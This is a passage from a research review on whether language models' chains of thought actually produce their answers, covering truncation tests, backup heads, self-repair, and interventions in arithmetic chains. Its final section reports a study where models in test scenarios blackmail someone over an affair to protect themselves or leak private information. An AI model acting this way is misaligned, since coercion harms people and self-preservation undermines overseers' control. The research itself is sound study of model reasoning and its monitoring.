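With a common source, $A = R$ again, but the internal result also shapes the chain. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT means chain of thought) draws this as a diagram with one arrow from the "actual reasoning" to the chain and another to the answer. It suggests the diagram for questions so easy that the model can answer them in one forward pass. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced something similar by fine-tuning reasoning models to associate particular questions with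 wrong answers. Some models then wrote chains that argued for the planted answer before giving it. The planted memory must have shaped those chains, but it may have influenced the answer through them, in which case the answer did depend on the text.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found internal features that had similar effects on the answer whether the model wrote a chain of thought or answered directly. This is consistent with a common source, but also with two routes that share some parts.

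In a text route with an idle backup, the chain produces the answer, and the internal result matters only if the chain supplies nothing:

$$A = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the chain supports a result} \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model may have already computed the answer internally without using it, just as Billy's rock is already in the air when Suzy's breaks the bottle. Or it may compute the answer internally only when the chain is missing, just as Black acts only when Jones is about to decide the other way.

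The two routes can also operate at once. A network scores every possible answer, and different parts of it can add to the same score. Reading 7.2 percent in the chain and multiplying internally might each raise option D's score enough for it to win. If $s_C(x)$ and $s_R(x)$ are the two routes' contributions to the score of option $x$, the model picks the option with the highest $s_C(x) + s_R(x)$.

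Some evidence suggests that both routes influence the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) put hints in prompts and estimated how much each hint affected the answer directly and how much through the chain. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the effect through the chain was clearly above zero for Llama-3.3-70B on both datasets, and in several cases it was larger than the direct effect. When the hint was in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

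Wang and colleagues disturbed each route separately and then both together. They added a misleading cue to the end of the chain and planted wrong answers by fine-tuning. Each disturbance changed some answers, and the two together changed more when they pointed to the same wrong answer. They conclude that both routes operate at the same time. However, their success rates are averages over many questions, and the same pattern would appear if a model used the chain for some questions and its memory for others.

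Finally, a recovery may begin only when the model encounters the error. Ordinarily $A = C$ and $R$ is empty, but a false step conflicts with the question and leads the model to work out the answer again. In the blog post's example, an experimenter takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before you name the language of Paris. The post argues that honesty favours "French", although a corruption test would score that answer as unfaithful.

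*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall that has the same structure. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them and ducks, which saves their life, but they would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, the inserted error leads the model to recalculate, and the recalculation produces the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without the error.

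### What each test would show

The table shows what should happen to the answer under each arrangement, assuming the direct route gives the original answer whenever it operates. Contradicting the chain means changing it to support a different answer while leaving the question in the text. Disabling the direct route leaves the original chain in place.

| Arrangement | Remove the chain | Contradict the chain | Disable the direct route | Disable both routes |
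| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No influence | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Common source | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Text route with idle backup | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Both routes operate | Same | Depends on which is stronger | Same | Changes |
| Recovery on meeting the error | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |

Removing the chain gives the same result in the first four rows, so a truncation test cannot distinguish a chain with no influence from one that produced the answer. Contradicting the chain distinguishes no influence from an idle backup, but not from a recovery. No influence and a common source give the same result in every column. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the internal result before the model writes the chain and see whether the chain changes too.

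The last row has different outcomes for an error and a cut because, in the 2023 tests, the model had more room to recalculate after an error. It went on writing and could redo the sum in text.

We can learn more from the two tests together than from either alone. Inserted mistakes had a larger effect than truncation on all eight tasks in 2023, and in the Qwen3 models that answered questions about documents, a wrong answer in the chain did far more damage than a deleted step. We would not expect this gap if the chain had no influence on the answer, or if the chain and the answer only shared a common source. We would expect it if the model had an idle backup, or if two routes were operating and the one through the text was stronger. However, a false statement might influence a model that would have ignored the original chain.

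Disabling the direct route is harder, because the question is normally still in the text when the model answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses attention masks, which can stop the answer tokens from drawing on the question while still letting them draw on the chain, or the reverse. The direct route may still partly survive, because the network processed the chain with access to the question, and its activations at the chain's tokens may already carry $R$.

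The same paper compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in its chain in 89.4 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3 percent. Yet blocking the chain shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less, so this measure would rank Qwen3-8B as less faithful even though it acknowledged the hint more often. The paper attributes this to a bias in the measure. A stronger direct route in Qwen3-8B would also produce this result, though the comparison doesn't show that it had one.

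An answer that stays the same without the direct route is similarly ambiguous. The idle backup arrangement could be reversed, so that the internal result produces the answer and the model uses the chain only if the internal result is missing. The answer would then stay the same in each of the first three columns. An unchanged answer in the third column therefore shows that the chain is enough to produce the answer, but the chain may still have been idle in the ordinary run.

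Under all five arrangements, the answer should change when both routes fail, so this column cannot distinguish between them. It is still a useful check, because if the answer stays the same, the researcher has missed a route or failed to disable one.

### How much an unchanged answer is worth

A short calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how weakly a truncation test can favour no influence over an idle backup. Let $p$ be the chance that the direct route alone gives the original answer when that answer came from the chain. If the chain has no influence, the original answer already came from the direct route, so removing the chain leaves it unchanged with probability 1, ignoring random variation for now. With an idle backup, the probability is $p$. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

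$$\frac{P(\text{unchanged} \mid \text{no influence})}{P(\text{unchanged} \mid \text{idle backup})} = \frac{1}{p}$$

At $p = 0.95$ the ratio is 1.05, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise their probability of no influence from 50 percent to about 51 percent. At $p = 0.25$, the rate for guessing among four options, the ratio is 4, and the same person should raise it to 80 percent.

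Many of the published results come from questions near the first case. On ARC (Easy), the 2023 model's accuracy was 96 percent both with and without a chain, so the two sets of answers had to agree on at least 92 percent of the questions, however the model produced them. One unchanged answer on ARC (Easy) therefore has a ratio of at most about 1.09.

Likelihood ratios from independent items multiply, so $n$ unchanged answers in a row give a ratio of $1/p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, 59 unchanged answers would favour no influence by 20 to 1. This assumes that a model always gives the same answer if its chain has no influence, but models usually sample their text at random. Let $s$ be the share of repeated, unaltered runs that give the same answer. If the chain has no influence, the chance of an unchanged answer is $s$, so each unchanged answer has a ratio of $s/p$ and each changed one has a ratio of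 $(1-s)/(1-p)$. The last column below gives roughly how many items it takes, on average, to reach 20 to 1 if the chain has no influence.

| $p$ | $s$ | Ratio, unchanged answer | Ratio, changed answer | Items for 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 610 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.07 | 3 |

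On easy questions, a little random variation multiplies the number of items needed by ten, and slightly more makes the test useless. On hard questions, random variation hardly matters. The items also have to be independent, but several cuts of one chain, or many chains for one question, largely repeat the same evidence.

A bigger difficulty is that $p$ must be estimated from something other than the truncation test. A match rate of 97 percent fits no influence with $s = 0.97$ and an idle backup with $p = 0.97$ equally well, however many items are tested. Questions on which the chain supports one answer and the direct route gives another can distinguish the two arrangements. The original answer should agree with the direct route if the chain has no influence, and with the chain if the backup is idle.

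### Why single interventions miss redundant causes

Researchers who study a network's internals face the same problem. They usually change one component at a time and watch the output. In Mueller's example of patching, a researcher runs a model on "The manager", replaces one component's activity with its activity on "The managers", and checks whether the model now favours "are" over "is". If the output hardly changes, the researcher leaves that component out of the explanation.

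Suppose two neurons can each drive a third almost to its maximum. When both are active, each adds very little to the other's effect, so removing either one changes little. A researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither contributes. Mueller calls this error systematic because it always hides redundant causes and no others. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, those kinds will be missing from our explanations, and testing more components one at a time will not reveal them.

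Mueller is more optimistic about preemption and writes that simple interventions would find the operating cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup makes up for part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, as Billy's rock does, removing the operating cause doesn't change the outcome, and the researcher misses both causes. Truncation tests are especially vulnerable to this problem because a match rate is based only on the final choice.

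Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated components of a large language model that operate at the same time and are each sufficient for the effect. The effects of separate causes in a network usually add up, so each cause has a measurable effect. This is a reason to compare log-probabilities, as *LIFT* does. If both routes operate, removing the chain may leave option D as the top answer but lower its probability.

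Mueller recommends changing several components together, and both removing causes where they were present and adding them where they were absent. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show why adding helps. They searched GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for OR gates, which are components that respond if any one of several inputs is active. The standard method starts from a normal run and corrupts one connection at a time. It misses part of each OR gate because the remaining connections keep the gate working. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring connections finds the whole gate, because any one connection is enough to activate it.

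Chen and colleagues confirmed that removing one connection from these gates had little effect, and found that the connections into a gate almost always served the same function. This is good evidence of redundancy. But an OR gate has the same form as the forest fire with two sufficient causes, so finding one does not show whether both inputs operated or one preempted the other.

The kind of intervention also affects the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a group of neurons in models from three families. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than resampling their activity did.

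Some metrics score a chain of thought as bypassed when intervening on it has no effect. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) defines its bypass score as 1 minus an index that compares the effect of intervening on a chain's tokens with the effect of intervening on control tokens. When both effects are tiny, the method sets the index to zero. A chain that produced the answer but had a complete backup would therefore get the highest possible bypass score. The paper does interpret a low index only as weak coupling under these particular interventions.

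### Classifying models by causal structure

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used interventions to sort models into four causal structures. They altered the chain and the instruction separately, keeping the other fixed, and checked whether accuracy changed significantly. They called the structure a causal chain if only altering the chain changed accuracy, a common cause if only altering the instruction did, full connection if both did, and isolation if neither did. Across 24 pairings of a model with a task, they found 4 causal chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 isolations.

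Their instruction differs from $Q$ because they reworded the task or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, but left the problem itself in place. An answer that comes straight from the problem can therefore count as isolation. They also treat a link as absent when its effect is not statistically significant, an inference that a backup undermines. They acknowledge that the classification is not strict and that most models probably mix reasoning with explaining.

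Bao and colleagues also gave models correct chains, so their data support finer distinctions than their labels do. GPT-3.5 solved 78.2 percent of addition problems with its own chains, 76.4 percent when the researchers replaced numbers in the chains at random, and 76.8 percent with correct step-by-step calculations. An idle backup doesn't fit these results, because the model should have followed the false numbers. A recovery could explain why the false numbers barely lowered accuracy, but if the model ordinarily took its answers from the chain, correct chains should have raised its accuracy to nearly 100 percent. The remaining possibilities are that the chain had no influence on the answer, that the two had a common source, or that a direct route to the answer was strong enough to override the chain. More than 60 percent of the incorrect chains in addition also came before correct answers,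 which is hard to explain if one internal result had fixed both.

On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 1.8 percent when its chain of thought contained random numbers, and rose to 100 percent when the chain was correct. The chain clearly controlled these answers, and Bao and colleagues classify the structure as a causal chain. But a model with an idle backup computation would produce the same results, so this classification does not rule out a backup.

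A follow-up, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), added reasoning models and treated their thinking and their visible steps as separate causes. On average, 63 percent of the tasks had a causal-chain structure in reasoning models, compared with 30 percent in ordinary ones. For DeepSeek-R1 on multiplication, replacing the thinking with random content lowered accuracy only from 99 to 98.8 percent, while replacing the visible steps lowered it to 65.2 percent. Fu and colleagues infer that the steps have a causal link to the answer and the thinking has none. But when they disturbed the thinking, the visible steps were still in the text and could have supplied the same result. They disturbed only one part at a time, so they would have missed this redundancy.

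The label for the same model and task can also change between papers. GPT-4 on GSM8K was classified as a causal chain in the 2024 paper but as isolation in the 2025 paper, where randomising the chain of thought lowered accuracy only from 94.6 to 93.2 percent.

### What evidence a backup hypothesis needs

A critic could object that we can always invent a backup computation to explain away an unchanged answer. If we accept every such explanation, no truncation test could be evidence that a chain of thought is unfaithful.

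Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, try to turn this into a mathematical argument. When they removed one sentence of the chain at a time, GPT-5.4's answer about the sentiment of a film review changed in 0.1 percent of cases. They reason that if a model has $k$ independent routes, each enough to produce the answer, removing a step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them, so at most $1/k$ of answers should change. They conclude that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd.

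The conclusion reverses the inequality. If 0.001 is at most $1/k$, then $k$ is at most 1,000, so there could be just two routes. Two are enough to explain the result, because if a step is removed from one, the other can still give the answer. If the second is the direct route, removing sentences from the chain doesn't affect it. Basu and Chakraborty concede that their estimate would be biased if the model compensates for the missing step. They argue against this on the grounds that shuffling the sentences gives consistent results, but shuffling wouldn't affect a direct route either.

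The objection still applies when someone merely assumes that a backup exists. Dyrkolbotn's standard, that we should treat a cause as preempted only on independent evidence, is relevant here too. At a minimum, the model should be able to give the same answer without a chain. Kimi-K2.5 appears to fail this test on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty report that it solved 96 percent of the problems with a chain and 2 percent without one, yet removing a single sentence from the chain changed only about 1 percent of its answers. On those figures, the direct route could not have been the backup, and the remaining sentences must have supplied what was missing. But the model also scored 3 percent without a chain on the sentiment task, where guessing between two options would score about 50 percent. Its direct answers may have been in a form the researchers could not score, so the 2 percent is weak evidence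 about what it can do internally.

The hypothesis also predicts that disabling both routes will change answers that stay the same when either one is disabled alone. If the backup starts only when the chain fails, its activity should increase after the researcher truncates the chain.

Even evidence of all these kinds might show only that the model has a second, direct route that can give the answer by itself. We would expect to find such a route even if the chain had no influence. To show that the direct route was only a backup, we also need evidence from the unaltered run that the model took its answer from the text.

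## Does interfering with one route make a language model switch to another?

The first signs that interference can make a backup more active came from experiments on single components of language models, using tasks without chain of thought.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The model adds up the outputs of all these parts at each position and uses the total at the last position to score every possible next token.

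Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of such sentences. In the last step, three attention heads called name movers attend to the name that has appeared only once and copy it to the output.

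They then disabled all three together, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences about other people. Mary's lead over John shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers called the eight most influential heads after the change backup name movers. In the undisturbed model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured John, so even in this first example it was unclear how idle the backups had been.

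Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout isn't necessary. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, on factual prompts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top choice, also lowered it less when the layer that promoted that choice was disabled. For layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

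McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how different these two changes are. Let $u$ be the input, $x$ a component that normally equals $u$, and $y$ the output:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Under self-repair, $f$ is an idle backup that stays at 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ if $x$ takes any other value. Under what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, $f = -x$, so another part of the network always cancels $x$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but $x$ produced the output only under self-repair. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original component or the parts that compensate for its loss should be held responsible for the output, and suggest approaching the question through Halpern's work on actual causation.

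Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests from selected tasks to ordinary text, and from whole layers to single heads. They disabled a head and compared the drop in a token's score with the amount the head had been adding to it directly. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

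Some of this repair involves no backup. Before a model computes its scores, it divides its total internal activity by a measure of that activity's size. Disabling a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining activity has more effect on the scores. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, though they call the figure a rough indication. They also found neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier heads. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a score and such a neuron subtracts $0.7x$. Disabling the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, and the network appears to have repaired the other $0.7x$.

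Rushing and Nanda also suggest a mechanism that would be a real backup. Several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest would do it and mark it as done, so later heads would do nothing. If a researcher disabled the early head, the job wouldn't be marked as done, and a later head would do it. To support this idea, Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2 Small's backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. They present the idea as speculative and note that some basic kinds of heads don't seem to have backups.

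### A standing opposition

A researcher who only compares a component's normal state with its complete removal can't tell whether another part switched on or had been responding to that component all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguished these possibilities by changing a component gradually.

Ahmad and colleagues gave four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. The models had to say which was which. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. The researchers set the core's activity to different points on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the activity is normal, at $0$ it no longer distinguishes the two statements,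 and at $-1$ it is what the opposite statement would have produced. At each point, they measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the right verdict.

A part that switches on should stay at its normal contribution until the core's signal becomes weak enough, and then rise. Instead, they found something close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

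Here $E_r$ is the contribution of part $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is what it contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning the part contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these parts counterweights. Their lines, fitted at three points on the scale, also predicted the contributions at two points in between fairly well.

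They then returned to the heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that self-repair mostly comes from a weakening of opposition already present in the undisturbed model, and that the network doesn't recruit anything new.

This helps distinguish an idle backup from one that is always active, but it doesn't always settle which one is present. Suppose a counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. It contributes $-2$ in the normal run and nothing once the core's signal has gone. It is always active in the normal run, but it works against the answer and could never produce it. Now suppose that $\text{own}_r = 2$ and the slope is the same. This part contributes nothing in the normal run and 2 towards the answer once the signal has gone, much as an idle backup would, except that its contribution grows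 gradually as the signal weakens. Both parts follow the law, and both would look like self-repair to someone who simply disabled the core.

The parts that Ahmad and colleagues highlight in their results are closer to the example with $\text{own}_r = 0$, because they pushed against the right answer in the undisturbed model. But the loss of that opposition can't by itself explain why the right answer survives. Something must still favour Mary once the name movers are gone, and it either did so all along or started when they were removed.

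The study covers one main task, with one-word answers, and the researchers chose to test parts whose weights connect them to words for truth and falsity. The straight line also holds only between $-1$ and $1$. Removing several sentences of reasoning is a much larger change than adjusting a neuron, so a backup for a chain of thought could still switch on even though these parts don't.

### Parallel pathways while a model reasons

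Because of backup heads, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to trace the pathways in a reasoning model without switching any of them off. In *How to think step-by-step*, they gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures. One puzzle says that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. The model writes out each inference before it answers.

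Dutta and colleagues began with the heads that write the next word of the reasoning to the output. They traced which earlier positions those heads attended to, then which heads had written the information there, and continued back to the first layer. Several heads wrote the same word at once. Some got it from the reasoning the model had already written, some from the question, and some from the worked examples in the prompt. The source also depended on the step, since some heads took the word from the chain when the model drew an inference but from the question when it copied a fact.

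This is good evidence that two sources can be active together when nobody has altered the text, but the network itself had been altered. Before tracing the pathways, Dutta and colleagues disabled the heads that seemed unimportant, which left a reduced model with about 90 percent of the original accuracy. If some of the disabled heads had been suppressing others, the reduced model could show pathways that are normally weaker. Their method also shows where a word came from, but not how much each source mattered or whether either would have been enough alone. Some heads contributed to the right output by collecting the word from a worked example, even though it played a different role there.

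*Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, reports similar results from later work, in which models often try to solve a problem directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two computations merge in later layers.

### Changing one number in a sum

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether altering a chain of thought changes how a model uses it. The task was adding two three-digit numbers, chosen because a model might be able to do this with or without written steps. The main model was gpt-oss-20b, which Scalena and colleagues also used.

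For 111 + 435, a typical chain splits the second number into 400, 30 and 5 and adds these one at a time: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. The sum then appears twice, once as the result and once in a reminder to output only that number. The wording varied between runs, so Kang and colleagues wrote 256 chains in one fixed format, changing only the numbers.

In the first experiment, they changed a number in the chain and looked at the next number the model produced. For example, they changed the second 511 to 611, so the chain read 111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =. A model that relies on this number should write 641, and a model that doesn't should write 541. Across five steps, the model followed the change 39.3 percent of the time on average. At the point where it only had to copy the finished sum, it followed the change about half the time.

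If the chain reads 541 + 5 = 646, the model can still get 546 by adding the 541 and 5 in the chain. Kang and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the copying step that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. Their follow-up analysis found that this step draws on several sources of the original answer.

They also changed more than one number at a time, and we learn much more from those changes than from the single ones. All of these results are in the appendix.

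| Number or numbers changed | Output | Followed the change (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 511 | Next sum (541) | 9.4 |
| Second 511 | Next sum (541) | 21.1 |
| Both | Next sum (541) | 100 |
| Second statement of the final sum | Answer to the user | 0 |
| Both statements of the final sum | Answer to the user | 99.2 |

When both copies said 611, the model wrote 641 every time, even though the question was still there and 111 + 400 = 611 is plainly wrong. The answer to the user also followed the chain almost every time when the last two statements of the sum agreed. From the single changes alone, we would have concluded that the model makes little use of these numbers. This clearly illustrates Mueller's point that changing one thing at a time hides redundant causes, and here much of the redundancy was inside the chain.

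However, the model usually kept the original result whichever copy the researchers changed, so something besides the two copies must have favoured it when they disagreed. Part of that influence came from earlier in the chain. When Kang and colleagues changed the second 511 and also the earlier mentions of 111 + 400 to match it, the model followed the change 58.8 percent of the time instead of 21.1 percent. They think the rest came from the two numbers in the question, which the model could use to work out the intermediate sum. If so, the model had a route from the question that visibly affected its answer only when the two copies disagreed.

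In many altered runs, the model gave substantial probability to both the original number and the altered one. Kang and colleagues conclude that a step usually both helps compute the result and justifies a result the model has computed another way, and that altering the chain shifts the balance between the two. These probabilities come from altered runs, though, so they don't show that both processes were equally active before the change.

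### When the model can keep writing

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model write the rest of the chain after the change, as Lanham and colleagues had done in 2023. They sorted the continuations by how the model dealt with the error.

| What the model did | Human labels, 60 chains (%) | Labels by a language model, 3,072 chains (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
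| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Added a step that absorbed the error | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3 | 6.0 |

Only the runs in the second row end in a different answer, so the 2023 measure would count about 97 percent of the human-labelled sample as signs of post hoc reasoning. Yet in most of those runs the model openly corrects the error. Kang and colleagues argue that correcting an error and carrying it through both suggest that the model is using its chain, even though they lead to different answers. They therefore reject the final answer as a measure of whether the original chain was faithful.

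They count the last two rows as justification, meaning that the model steered the chain towards an answer it already had. The evidence for this is stronger in some cases than others. In one continuation, the model was adding 148 and 753 and followed the error to 601, but then gave the correct sum, 901, which can't have come from the faulty steps. In another, the model was adding 252 and 175 when the researchers changed 100 to 500, and it continued with 252 + 500 − 325. Kang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model already had the final sum, but it only needed to rewrite 175, which was given in the question, as 500 − 325.

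An explicit correction is also ambiguous, because the model may have checked the step and found it wrong, or it may already have had the right sum and noticed that the step didn't lead there. The human percentages come from only five addition problems, with 12 changes to each, so they are less certain than a sample of 60 suggests. Kang and colleagues add that a continuation, however we interpret it, shows what the model did after the error, not what it would have done without one.

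### What changes inside the network

Because the model corrected errors so often, Kang and colleagues hypothesized that it normally relies on the written steps but stops relying on a step when it conflicts with the rest of the text. They tested this mainly on the step that adds the tens, 511 + 30 = 541.

Changing the text affects the network from its first layer, so every later layer can respond. In the third experiment, the researchers left the text alone and used patching. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activity at the second 511 with activity from a run on a different problem, where the number in that place was, say, 611. When they patched the first few layers, the model mostly kept its original result. Between layers 5 and 19 it mostly followed the change, and after that it mostly kept its original result again. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect conflicts in the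 text, so a change made after those layers goes undetected. Changes in the last layers mostly have no effect because the result is already fixed by then.

Patching in the middle layers may work at least partly because it changes more than the digits, and not only because it avoids detection. In the run that supplied the new activity, 611 fitted the rest of the chain. By the middle layers, the activity at that position may represent more than the digits, including the fact that the previous sum also came to 611. Patching it in would then be similar to changing both copies at once, which made the model follow the change every time.

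The fourth experiment is stronger evidence for the hypothesis. An attention pattern is how much each attention head draws on each earlier position in the text. If the model stops relying on a number that looks wrong, its attention pattern should change, and forcing it to keep its usual pattern should make it rely on the number again. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems with unaltered chains. They then changed a number in each of the 256 chains and made the model use the recorded patterns.

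With these patterns in place, the model followed the change 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent when its attention could adjust. (The share of chains with a correction is also 73.3 percent, but that is a separate result.) Because imposing an attention pattern from another problem might disrupt the model, the researchers also ran a control with patterns from 20 problems whose chains they had altered. With those patterns, the model followed the change only 14.7 percent of the time. The effect therefore depended on whether the pattern came from an altered run, since imposing a pattern from another problem was not enough to produce it.

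Kang and colleagues also looked for an internal signal that marks a number as suspect. They identified a direction in the network's activity that makes a model more likely to go back over its reasoning. When they subtracted it at one layer, the model followed the altered number 56.6 percent of the time, up from 21.1 percent. Subtracting random directions of similar size had no effect. But the average difference in activity between altered and unaltered runs was small and barely aligned with this direction. They consider the result inconclusive, and how the network marks a conflict remains unknown.

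They suggest that a model learns to respond like this because much of its training text contains small mistakes and training rewards it for reaching the right answer. A model that could only follow its own last line would do worse. A backup for a written step is therefore less puzzling than one for an attention layer, because models encounter wrong steps in ordinary use, whereas nobody normally disables their layers.

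### Holding attention fixed

The fourth experiment resembles Halpern's treatment of Suzy and Billy, in which the bottle's shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit it. Kang and colleagues don't make this comparison. In their experiment, changing 511 to 611 usually leaves the next sum at 541, but the sum usually changes if we also hold fixed where the model was attending. By Halpern's standard, this is evidence that the 511 was a cause of the 541 in the ordinary run, even though the sum depended little on the 511 in the ordinary test.

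The match isn't exact, because Halpern's definition requires the actual values from the run in question, and these patterns came from other problems. They show how the model typically distributes its attention over a chain in this format. Kang and colleagues averaged over 20 problems because they found that the patterns vary between problems, with different heads sometimes doing similar jobs. A closer match would use the attention pattern from the same problem's unaltered chain, with a control for any damage from freezing it. The current experiment is better evidence about how this step usually works than about any one sum.

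It also concerns only how one number produces the next, so someone could accept that 511 produced 541 and still doubt that the whole chain produced the answer to the user. The best evidence on that question is the 99.2 percent figure in the appendix, but it comes from changing the text, so it doesn't show what produced the answer in the unaltered run.

### How far the result reaches

The attention result is clearest at the step that Kang and colleagues featured. At most other steps, the attention patterns from unaltered runs also made the model follow the change more often, but there were exceptions. When the model added the hundreds, freezing its attention sometimes made it produce numbers close but not equal to the original or the altered result. When it copied the final sum, it followed the change less often with either set of frozen patterns than when its attention was not frozen. The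 researchers suspect that freezing attention damages the network somewhat and that the original answer is less affected because it has more sources.

The task is also very easy for a current model. On harder problems, a model should be less able to reach the final answer directly, although it may still be able to redo each step easily. Kang and colleagues repeated the first experiment with two other prompts and with a small DeepSeek model. In these repeats, most steps either nearly always followed the change or nearly always kept the original result, and the DeepSeek model followed the change significantly more often. For one of those prompts, patching by layer gave a pattern similar to the main one. But they ran the attention experiment only on gpt-oss-20b, and even their unaltered chains followed a template that the model hadn't written.

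Patching may also create the effect it seems to reveal. Kang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Aleksandar Makelov and others, who found that manipulating part of a network that doesn't normally matter can activate a dormant pathway and change the output. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this. If patching did activate a dormant pathway here, the model would follow the changed number only because the patch had opened a route from that number to the next sum. The ordinary run might not have used that route.

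This objection is serious for the patching by layer, where the researchers put foreign activity directly into the network. It is weaker against the attention experiment, because the researchers restored a pattern of attention that the model uses in ordinary runs, and the control with altered patterns didn't have the same effect. Still, combining a pattern from one problem with the numbers from another creates a state that the network would never reach by itself. The experiment makes it likely that the model relies more on this step in ordinary runs than the simple test suggests, but we can't take 73.3 percent as a measure of how much more.

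### Sentences from the model and sentences from outside

If models respond to text that doesn't fit, a change that does fit should have a larger effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on decisions instead of sums. In one scenario, a model can protect itself by threatening to expose someone's affair. In another, it can blow the whistle by reporting private information. The researchers added sentences to the chain that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns.

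The researchers wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from another model's chains or from the same model's chains in a different context. For the rest, they had the model continue its own chain many times from the same point and kept the continuations that expressed the meaning they wanted. They call this resampling.

Sentences from outside the chain had almost no effect on how often the model went through with the action. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing altogether. Sentences that the same model had written in another context had about as little effect as handwritten ones, so the effect probably depended on whether a sentence fitted the chain rather than whether it was in the model's style.

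The difference was smaller in the text right around the new sentence. In the blackmail scenario, sentences from outside had no visible effect there in 25 to 28 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for resampled sentences. But the model changed its plan after 62 to 65 percent of outside sentences, close to the 67 percent for resampled ones. Many of these changes evidently didn't last. Macar and colleagues say that models often ignore inserted sentences or soon overwrite them, the same kind of recovery that Kang and colleagues saw in arithmetic.

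Deleting a sentence has a similar problem, because the model may restate it a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and the decision to blackmail hardly changed without them. Statements that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. Deleting each sentence only once made all these kinds of statement look about equally important.

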